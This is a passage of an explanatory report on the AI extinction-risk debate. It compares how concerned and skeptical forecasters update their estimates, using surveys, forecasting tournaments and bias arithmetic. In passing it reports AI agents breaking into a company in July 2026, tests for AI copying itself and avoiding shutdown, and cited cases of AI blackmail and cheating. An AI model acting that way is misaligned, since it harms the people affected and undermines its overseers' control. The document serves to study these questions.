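The wording of the questions also matters. In the 2022 round, Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts, found a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment because people fail to control AI, but only 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, although the general question includes the narrower one. Different people answered the two questions, and small differences between groups can move a median from one round number to the next. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on the wording, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues.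 In the 2024 round, wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of automation. Researchers' median year for an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median year for an even chance of every occupation being automated was 2098.

The answer format can matter more than the question's wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* describes a 2023 survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered with odds of one in some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most people, but few have practice with very small ones, and some who wrote 5% may have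 meant only that extinction was unlikely.

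## Comparing how the two camps respond to the same evidence

The people who speak for each camp are a selected group, so it helps to look at studies in which both camps did the same exercise. An observer can then compare how the camps behaved without deciding which was right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other global threats. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to two years ahead. Both groups estimated the chances of various disasters, read each other's reasons and revised their estimates. The institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would say.

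According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who finished were probably more interested in the subject than those who left.

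People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This fits the charge of apocalyptic appeal better than YouGov's poll did (Section 4), because it suggests that some people find disaster likelier whatever the cause. But it fits the charge of normalcy bias equally well, since it means that other people find every disaster unlikely. The pattern could also be reasonable, because someone who expects AI to help terrorists design a virus should give higher estimates for both AI and engineered diseases.

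### Two explanations of the deadlock

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, say the deadlock would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem recommends. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when nobody would soon find out whether they were wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also expected others' long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were.

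The extreme long-range forecasts can also be explained without bias. An astronomer who expects a comet to hit in 2090 will make ordinary forecasts for the next five years and alarming ones for the century. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it outperforms people would do the same. A superforecaster's 1% estimate won't be checked soon either, so both groups could make long-range forecasts without soon being proved wrong.

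The overestimates of other people's views look more like a difference between the camps. The institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Still, a habit shared by everyone could produce much of this. Suppose the median estimate is 1%, and each participant guesses it by taking the geometric mean of the true median and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 20% will guess about 4.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. Someone whose own estimate is 0.1% will guess about 0.3%, which is 0.7 points too low. Both make the same kind of mistake, but the worried person's is about five times larger in percentage points.

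Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the results. Feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and one participant had forgotten the topic by then. Many people wrote their notes hastily, and each team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had bred "tribal stubbornness". All of this would have discouraged both groups from changing their minds.

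### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more conversation, in the adversarial collaboration whose final estimates appear in Section 1. The organizers chose 22 people for their disagreement about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that might settle the dispute.

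| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
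| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. A future in which AI takes control but billions of people survive would not count. One reader of the results objected because he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The 20% may therefore understate how worried the concerned participants were.

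The concerned lowered their estimate by five percentage points, 250 times as far as the skeptics moved. Proportionally, though, the two camps were about equally hard to move, since the concerned cut their estimate by a fifth and the skeptics raised theirs by a fifth. Proportions are the better measure for tiny probabilities, because a skeptic who started at 0.10% would have had to multiply her estimate by about 50 to move five points.

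The arguments don't seem to have caused much of this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three might have lowered their estimates without meeting a skeptic.

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the two groups had not misunderstood each other, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. The organizers also noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered more email. They suggested that skeptics may be more conscientious. The concerned participants may instead have been busier.

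The last three rows of the table count against the crudest versions of the charges. These skeptics expected very capable AI this century and nearly a one in three chance of severe harm eventually, though "severe harm" included outcomes milder than extinction, such as widespread misery. The two groups differed mainly on timing. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both are generalizations from history, and neither group's choice shows that it was driven by wishes or fears.

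### What each side said would change its mind

The participants' most useful result was a set of *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change each side's risk estimate for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics said they would worry more if this happened, and the concerned said they would worry less if it didn't.

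Even so, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody will observe by 2030. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about questions of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, and most gave little weight to theoretical arguments. A breakthrough in alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned group but barely change the skeptics' views, without either group ignoring evidence it had called important.

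Both groups were nonetheless open to some evidence. For at least half of each group, the organizers found a question whose answer would moderately change the person's estimate of the risk. They illustrate this with two imaginary people, each considering an event she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person starts at 25% and will drop to 6.2% if her event happens or rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. A skeptic starts at 1% and will rise to 3.37% if her event happens or drop to 0.41% if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, the possible results average to each person's starting estimate, because anyone who expects to become more worried on balance should be more worried already. If the events happen, the concerned person's estimate falls by a factor of about four and the skeptic's rises by a factor of more than three.

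Both sides also gave a lot of weight to whether people they respected would change their minds. The skeptics expected to follow their peers too, which matters for the complaint that Rationalists sound alarmed because everyone around them does (Section 1). The institute thinks the more likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests she has learned something, but it can't rule out a simple wish to agree.

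### Who forecast better

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the other group. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
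|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts gave each of the four results 2 to 4 times the probability that the superforecasters' did. Faster progress than expected explains all four, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to 2 or 4 than to the 65 or so that comes from multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent. A ratio of 65 would be a strong reason to trust the experts more about AI progress, but these results probably give a much weaker one.

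The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because the experts did worse outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example, and the experts more so. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

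Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, which gives some support to the habit of expecting things to continue (Section 5). But the rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and Alexander's rock also does well on those.

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of the long-term risks, so accuracy didn't favor either view of extinction. The superforecasters' earlier record still counts in their favor, but experts answering questions in their own fields matched them in this study. If Maria and Tom (Section 3) had equal records, Elga's rule would give each of them a 50% chance of being the one who is right. The weak correlation can't show that skill at forecasting AI is unrelated to skill at judging its dangers, because it comes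 from 38 questions, most of them about other subjects.

One reader of the 2023 results noticed that several forecasters with the best recent scores in Alexander's competition gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that someone with high estimates of his own was more likely to notice the pattern.

### How guests on one podcast disagree

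Studies of volunteers don't settle how the camps argue in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third combined their work. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

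The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one to find where they disagreed. They separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled something else. About 40% of the roots were about what causes what, and about 26% were forecasts. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, and values made up only 11% of the roots. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and whether countermeasures that worked against past technologies would work when there is no second chance.

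On any given topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Pessimists used slightly more premises per conclusion, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47 for optimists. Skeptics could say that longer chains of reasoning have more steps that could be wrong. The researchers suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to make a fuller case.

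The study also catalogs each side's arguments, including some about the other side's motives. Six speakers each argued on the pessimistic side that complacency, denial or motivated reasoning explains the lack of caution. Of the optimistic arguments, two are that films and novels taught people to fear robots, one is that men in science who feel their status slipping are to blame, and one is that the fear is religious. These make up 6 of the 115 pessimistic arguments and 4 of the 101 optimistic ones, or about one in twenty on each side.

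With counts this small, the similarity may be due to chance, and it depends on which arguments one counts. The religious comparison is partly a criticism of the evidence, and leaving it out lowers the optimists' count from 4 to 3. Adding four arguments, whose complaints include that people can use fear of AI to control regulation, raises it from 4 to 8. The count also covers only guests whom one host chose to invite.

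Motives may still matter even though the speakers disagree about causes. A person who wants AI to be safe will rarely give that wish as a reason. He will say that engineers can add safeguards as they go, and his wish may affect how readily he believes it. Koçak and colleagues say that the reasons people give may differ from the reasoning that led them to their views, and they make no claims about why anyone argued as they did.

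### Conceding a point in public

In September 2026 Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models (Section 2), as one would expect of a skeptic given the forecasting scores. He still dismisses most extinction scenarios. Someone worried about AI could call that stubborn, arguing that a person surprised by AI's progress should become more worried about where it leads.

The appropriate change may be small, though. The expert panel in Section 1 put the risk at 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Suppose these are the only two possibilities. Someone who accepts both figures, and who raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% after being surprised, should raise her estimate of the risk from 3.6% to 5.2%. Pinker gives no such numbers, but a person could admit a large error about AI's abilities and still reasonably change his view of the danger only a little.

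The concerned had fewer occasions to make a matching concession. AI's faster progress embarrassed mainly people who had doubted it, while the concerned said they would be reassured if dangerous abilities had not appeared by 2030, which can't be known until then. A list of public concessions compiled in 2026 would therefore contain more skeptics even if both camps were equally honest about their mistakes.

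In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI began recommending a slower pace, but they had been concerned about AI for years (Section 6).

### Why equal stubbornness does not show equal bias

Two jurors argue for a week about whether a man robbed a shop, and neither changes their mind. One has studied the security footage carefully, and the other is the man's cousin. They are equally stubborn, but only the cousin is biased. People may keep their view because they have already taken the other side's arguments into account and have little reason to change their minds when they hear them again, or because they refuse to consider those arguments at all.

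How far the 2023 participants should have moved depends on how strong the arguments they heard were. The skeptics raised their estimate of the risk and the concerned lowered theirs, each by about a fifth. Suppose the discussion produced new evidence that was three times as probable if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. The skeptics should then have gone from 0.10% to about 0.30%, and the concerned from 25% to 50%, so the skeptics moved too little and the concerned moved in the wrong direction. If the evidence pointed equally strongly the other way, the concerned should have dropped to 10% and the skeptics to about 0.03%, so the skeptics moved in the wrong direction. In either case, one camp responded much worse than the other, even though both changed their estimates by about the same proportion.

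It can also be reasonable for both groups to move slightly toward each other. They had read different things beforehand, so each could learn something from the other. Each also found that capable people who understood its arguments still disagreed, which is some reason to be less sure.

A better test would compare how far people move with how far they said they would. The 2023 participants gave separate estimates for 2100 conditional on each way a crux could turn out. If METR reports by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the skeptics hardly change their estimates, they will have moved less than they said they would. The same will be true of the concerned if no such report appears and they remain at 20%. An observer could measure both shortfalls without having any opinion about AI.

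The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a partial version of this test. It was the kind of real harmful behavior the skeptics had asked to see, though it isn't clear that it would have counted under METR's question. The institute could ask the same 22 people for their estimates now. Some would have good reasons for not moving as they had predicted, because of other events since 2023 that nobody asked them about. But those events should raise some people's estimates and lower others'. If nearly everyone in one camp gave a reason for returning to their original estimate, while the other camp's explanations were mixed, that would be evidence of a difference in bias.

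## Adding up the two lists

An outsider who has checked each charge of bias separately still has to combine the results. The obvious method is to count the charges that seem to hold against each camp and trust the camp with fewer.

### Why counting entries fails

*Comparative bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a small count of this kind. The poster took only the biases under the letter A in Wikipedia's long list and asked how each might affect a Rationalist thinking about existential risk. Three went in the column for more concern:

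- anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first thing one hears
- the availability cascade, in which a claim seems truer the more often people repeat it
- attentional bias, in which recurring thoughts color what a person notices

The column for less concern had two biases: the ambiguity effect, which makes people avoid options with unknown odds, and the availability heuristic, which makes events seem likelier when examples come easily to mind. The poster expected a full list to have dozens on each side and asked how anyone should deal with that.

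The three-to-two count would be useless even if all five biases were real, because they may differ greatly in strength. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk, three biases each multiply a person's odds by 1.1, and a fourth halves them. Three of the four biases push toward alarm, but the person ends up with an estimate of about 7%.

A single bias can also act many times over. Seth Herd, who studied the brain mechanisms of bias before he moved to AI safety research, tries to estimate the total effect in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026). He considers how people frame a question and how they select, evaluate and remember evidence. He counts each of these twice, because people have their own biases and also absorb those of the people they trust. For a typical person, the eight factors multiply the odds of a favored belief by about 9, which he reduces to 6.6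 because the biases don't always push the same way. A belief that deserved 50% confidence would end up above 86%. A very careful person would reach only 58%, and a motivated person in an echo chamber more than 97%. Herd describes these figures as little better than order-of-magnitude guesses, and some of the factors as wild guesses. But if he is even roughly right, "motivated reasoning" can have more effect than several other entries on a list combined.

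Entries also overlap. An engineer's salary and her pride in her work often come from the same job. If her salary already makes her reassurance almost useless as evidence, her pride can weaken it only slightly more.

Most of the biases on the two lists affect only part of a camp. If the wish to play savior strongly affects one in ten people concerned about AI risk, it can hardly change the group's median estimate, though it may affect the person journalists call most often.

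Three of the five biases in the list above could push people either way. The availability heuristic is listed as reducing concern, presumably because nobody can remember an extinction. But it could increase concern in someone who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company or seen a film about killer robots. Anchoring could raise or lower someone's estimate of the risk, depending on whether they first heard 20% or 0.1%. The ambiguity effect might stop a donor from funding AI safety, or a government from allowing superhuman AI, because nobody knows the odds.

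### What a tally does to an estimate

A better method is to work out a likelihood ratio for each speaker's statement, allowing for bias as with the single biased speaker in Section 2, and then multiply the ratios. The numbers in this first illustration are invented.

An outsider again thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a real danger of extinction. A warning from a safety researcher under some pressure to be alarming has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as before. An executive under heavier pressure to be calming would reassure her with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.9 if it weren't, a ratio of about 0.89. If she hears both, and they reached their views independently, her new odds are

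1/9 × 1.5 × 0.89 ≈ 0.148

This is a probability of about 13%. The executive is clearly the more biased of the two, but learning this moved the listener's estimate by only three percentage points, because she had already discounted both speakers heavily and little evidence remained on either side.

If the two were equally biased, with the executive's ratio at 0.67, the ratios would multiply to 1 and the listener would stay at 10%. An exact tie between experts leaves her with whatever she believed before, though people sometimes treat it as a reason to say fifty-fifty.

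| Estimate before hearing either speaker | After equal biases | After the lopsided pair above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 1.3% |
| 10% | 10% | about 13% |
| 50% | 50% | about 57% |

The last column varies much more from row to row than it differs from the middle column. Two outsiders who agree completely about everyone's biases can still disagree about AI because they started with different priors.

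A lopsided tally matters more when there are many independent speakers. If the outsider heard ten such researchers and ten such executives, all independent, her estimate would rise from 10% to about 66%. If the ten researchers all took their view from one essay, and the ten executives took theirs from one speech, she should stay at 13%. The real debate is somewhere in between, because people on each side read one another. To use a tally, she would need to know how many separate judgments she was hearing, and the lists of biases don't include that.

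### Equal on which scale?

The second illustration uses the final median estimates from the 2023 forecasting exercise, 20% and 0.12% (Section 8). It assumes that bias distorted both by the same amount, which nobody has tested.

If bias adds or subtracts percentage points, the undistorted estimate is halfway between them, at about 10%. Each camp is then wrong by about ten points. If bias multiplies or divides the odds, the undistorted odds are the geometric mean of the two camps' odds:

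√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

This is a probability of about 1.7%, and each camp's odds are wrong by a factor of about 14. "The biases cancel" could therefore mean a probability of 10% or 1.7%, depending on which scale is used.

The 1.5% in Section 1 is the geometric mean of the two camps' probabilities of catastrophe. Averaging odds is better because the result of averaging probabilities depends on whether one uses the chances of catastrophe or the chances of avoiding it. The camps' chances of avoiding catastrophe are 80% and 99.88%, and the geometric mean of those is about 89.4%, which implies a risk of 10.6%. With odds, the risk is 1.7% either way.

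The choice of scale can also reverse which side looks more biased. Suppose an observer is somehow sure that the evidence supports 5%.

| Distance from 5% | Concerned (20%) | Skeptics (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|
| In percentage points | 15 | about 4.9 |
| As a factor in the odds | about 4.8 | about 44 |

On the first scale, the concerned are three times as far off as the skeptics. On the second, the skeptics are off by a factor nine times as large as the concerned group's. The ranking reverses between the scales for any risk estimate between about 1.7% and 10%, so two people could agree on the risk and on every fact about the camps and still disagree about which camp is more biased.

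It makes sense to measure bias in odds rather than percentage points. If an unbiased estimate of the risk would be 5%, bias can lower it by at most five points but raise it by up to 95, so percentage points limit how biased a skeptic can appear. Odds can be wrong by any factor in either direction. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence also multiplies the odds, and a bias often amounts to counting evidence as stronger or weaker than it is.

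*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the opposite choice for a related problem, combining two experts' estimates. If one expert says 1% and the other 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that averaging log odds can give incoherent results. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.4% instead of 100%.

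Some readers replied that the odds method does better on real forecasting questions. One offered a lottery as a counterexample to plain averaging. If nine people correctly say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

Plain averaging is exactly right in one situation, when one expert's estimate is correct, the other's adds nothing, and the listener can't tell which is which. An outsider who thinks this about AI, and considers each camp equally likely to be the reliable one, should say 10%. An outsider who thinks both camps are biased by the same factor should say 1.7%. Assuming the camps are equally likely to be biased therefore gives an estimate about six times as high as assuming they are equally biased.

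Herd's guesses suggest that bias could explain a large part of the gap between 20% and 0.12%, even if the two camps knew the same things. If the evidence supported 1.7% and both camps had the bias he assigns to a typical person, one would end up at about 10% and the other at about 0.26%. But he might have overestimated the effects of bias, and the camps might not be typical.

### The case that the concerned are more biased

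The best argument for this view is that some of the most prominent people who warn about AI get their friends, employer, reputation and theory of the danger from a single community. Such a person would find it hard to change her mind about the theory without putting the rest at risk. Skeptics have no equivalent community. A Harvard psychologist, a linguist and a group of forecasters don't belong to one close-knit circle, and several of them have little to lose by admitting a higher risk.

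Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares, two leading believers, neither foresaw language models nor predicted that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these facts all along. Barnett and colleagues add that the misbehavior Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien motives, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitic outbursts, is all typical of humans. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares have counted evidence for human-like motives as evidence for alien ones, as one would expect from motivated reasoning.

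Believers can reply that this case covers a small part of their camp. Most of the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey do not depend on that community for a living, and half of them gave the danger at least a 10% chance. Hinton and Bengio came to the same worry after long careers outside it. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always made them too vague to be proved wrong. Vagueness is a fault in a theory, but it doesn't show that bias produced the theory. Barnett and colleagues' own company would benefit if people stopped worrying, so anyone who discounts Yudkowsky's judgment because of his attachments has to discount theirs too.

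### The case that skeptics are more biased

The best case that the biases are asymmetric rests on what people would like to be true. Almost everyone would prefer AI to be safe, and those who build it also have money and a good conscience at stake. Even the concerned mostly like technology, and many of them hope that advanced AI will cure diseases and postpone death, so when they argue against building it soon, they are arguing against something they want. Loyalty to friends and the wish to be proved right bias them toward alarm, but on this account they also have a strong bias toward calm, while skeptics are mostly biased only toward calm.

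A skeptic can answer that a shared wish, like a shared normalcy bias (Section 5), can't explain why the two camps differ. Suppose the wish for a good future halves the odds that everyone gives to catastrophe. Correcting for it would raise the concerned camp's estimate from 20% to about 33% and the skeptics' from 0.12% to about 0.24%. Both camps would have underestimated the risk, but they would have been equally biased.

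The believer might say that concerned people have overcome the wish to believe things will be fine and skeptics haven't. But to know that, she would need to know that the evidence favors the concerned, which is the question in dispute. It also isn't obvious that people always believe the more comfortable thing, since about a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime (Section 4). And the forecasters whose low estimates are hardest to dismiss as wishful thinking are not the people with the strongest motive for calm, such as executives and investors.

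### The case for going back to the arguments

Some participants in the debate think neither side should accuse the other of motivated reasoning. People who want faster AI development have reasons to play down the risks, and people who want a pause have reasons to play down the benefits. Both the risks and the benefits could be enormous, so these participants see no reason to assume that one side is much more prone to denial. They would rather argue about how large the risk is and how much the benefits are worth. Accusations of motivated reasoning also tend to sound hostile and could polarize two camps that still need to talk to each other.

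Herd reaches a similar position from psychology. He found that he liked people more, and became less sure of many of his own beliefs, once he attributed disagreements to bias and cognitive limits rather than stupidity or malice. He concludes that nearly everyone is too confident.

The fact that both sides face pressure doesn't imply that they face equal pressure. Refusing to compare the pressures helps whichever side is more biased.

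The other reply is that going back to the arguments doesn't remove bias, because bias can affect how people set them up. Herd compares two careful analyses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe and multiplied his probabilities for them to get about 5% (later 10%). Soares listed three things that must all go right for people to survive, thought each unlikely, and concluded that the risk was above 90%.

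A made-up example shows how much depends on this choice. Someone who thinks each of six steps toward disaster is 60% likely will put the risk at about 5%, since 0.6^6 is about 0.047. If she instead thinks each of three conditions for survival is 46% likely, she will put the risk at about 90%. All her answers are close to 50%, but the first calculation requires every step to happen for disaster, while the second requires every condition to hold for survival. In practice the conditions aren't independent, so the probabilities should depend on the earlier steps. Herd says he can bring both analyses into line with his own estimate, but only with work.

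These replies don't refute the advice to study the arguments. An outsider who follows it should try both framings of the question before trusting either result, and should notice which one came naturally. Herd's point about overconfidence is useful mainly at the extremes. It gives a person at 95% a reason to lower their estimate and a person at 0.01% a reason to raise it, but someone at 10% can't use it to decide which way to move.

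### How people misuse the lists

The most common error is to list only the opponent's biases. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, for example, explains skepticism about these risks through five invented characters, including a manager who wants a promotion and a scientist who learned as a child to deny whatever frightened him. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) It acknowledges that there are rational arguments for skepticism but sets them aside as a different subject. Even a reader convinced that skeptics are biased has seen only half of the comparison. A commenter on *Comparative bias* called listing only the other side's biases an "extremely cheesy tactic" and added that people who do it seem to show confirmation bias about the claim that others are biased.

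A second error is to compare one camp's worst members with the other's best. Comparing Jensen Huang, who sells AI chips, with Bengio, who turned against the direction of his own life's work, makes skeptics look mercenary. Believers look deranged if the Zizians are compared with skeptical forecasters who have outstanding records. A fairer comparison matches people in similar positions, such as Huang with Amodei, or Pinker with a worried academic who has no money in AI.

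People also count one bias several times under different names. A commenter on the five characters thought most of them show a single bias, motivated reasoning. The skeptics' list has the same problem, because "apocalyptic thinking", "self-importance" and "wanting to play savior" can all describe one person's pleasure in a dramatic role. Suppose this pleasure has doubled the odds someone gives for an AI catastrophe, and she now says 20%. Correcting for it once gives about 11%. Correcting for it three times, under three names, gives about 3%, which is too low.

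Yudkowsky warned about this kind of misuse in his April 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He had told his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to herself too, not only to people she disagreed with. She replied, "Are you kidding? This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

Yudkowsky worries that a list of biases gives people more ways to attack whatever they already dislike. He describes a man who learned that experts are overconfident, said he would therefore expect history to continue as before, and then made a complicated and doubtful forecast of his own. Yudkowsky later told the same man that clever people are good at defending false beliefs. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of doing this, without pointing to any flaw in his argument.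 Yudkowsky calls such a move a "Fully General Counterargument" because it works equally well against true and false claims. An accusation like this has a likelihood ratio of 1, since someone could make it whether or not the opponent was right.

Both camps in the AI debate can use their lists this way. Believers can dismiss any reason for calm as normalcy bias, and skeptics can dismiss any reason for alarm as apocalyptic thinking. Yudkowsky's essay applies to his own side as much as to his critics, and he would presumably agree, since he insists that people turn their skepticism on themselves.

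In *Seq Rerun: Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a reader of the essay noticed that he could easily think of plausible biases to accuse an opponent of, and that onlookers would probably believe him even if the accusations were false. He struggled to imagine doing the same with mathematics. Onlookers can check a proof, but few can check whether someone's mother, salary or social circle has affected his judgment.

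Part of the evidence behind the essay has since weakened. Yudkowsky relied on a 2006 experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people with more political knowledge were more biased because they had more material for arguing against unwelcome facts. According to Herd, later studies have not confirmed that expertise makes bias worse, but they have found that it doesn't usually reduce bias either. Knowing the names of the biases on both lists therefore probably won't make a reader of the AI debate more or less fair.

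Caulfield (2020), in *Memorizing Lists of Cognitive Biases Won’t Help*, makes fun of a poster who urged people to bookmark a list of more than 200 biases to think better. He finds such concepts useful for looking back at a mistake, but prefers methods that help people avoid particular biases as they work. In the AI debate, for example, people might write down how strong an argument seems before learning which camp made it.
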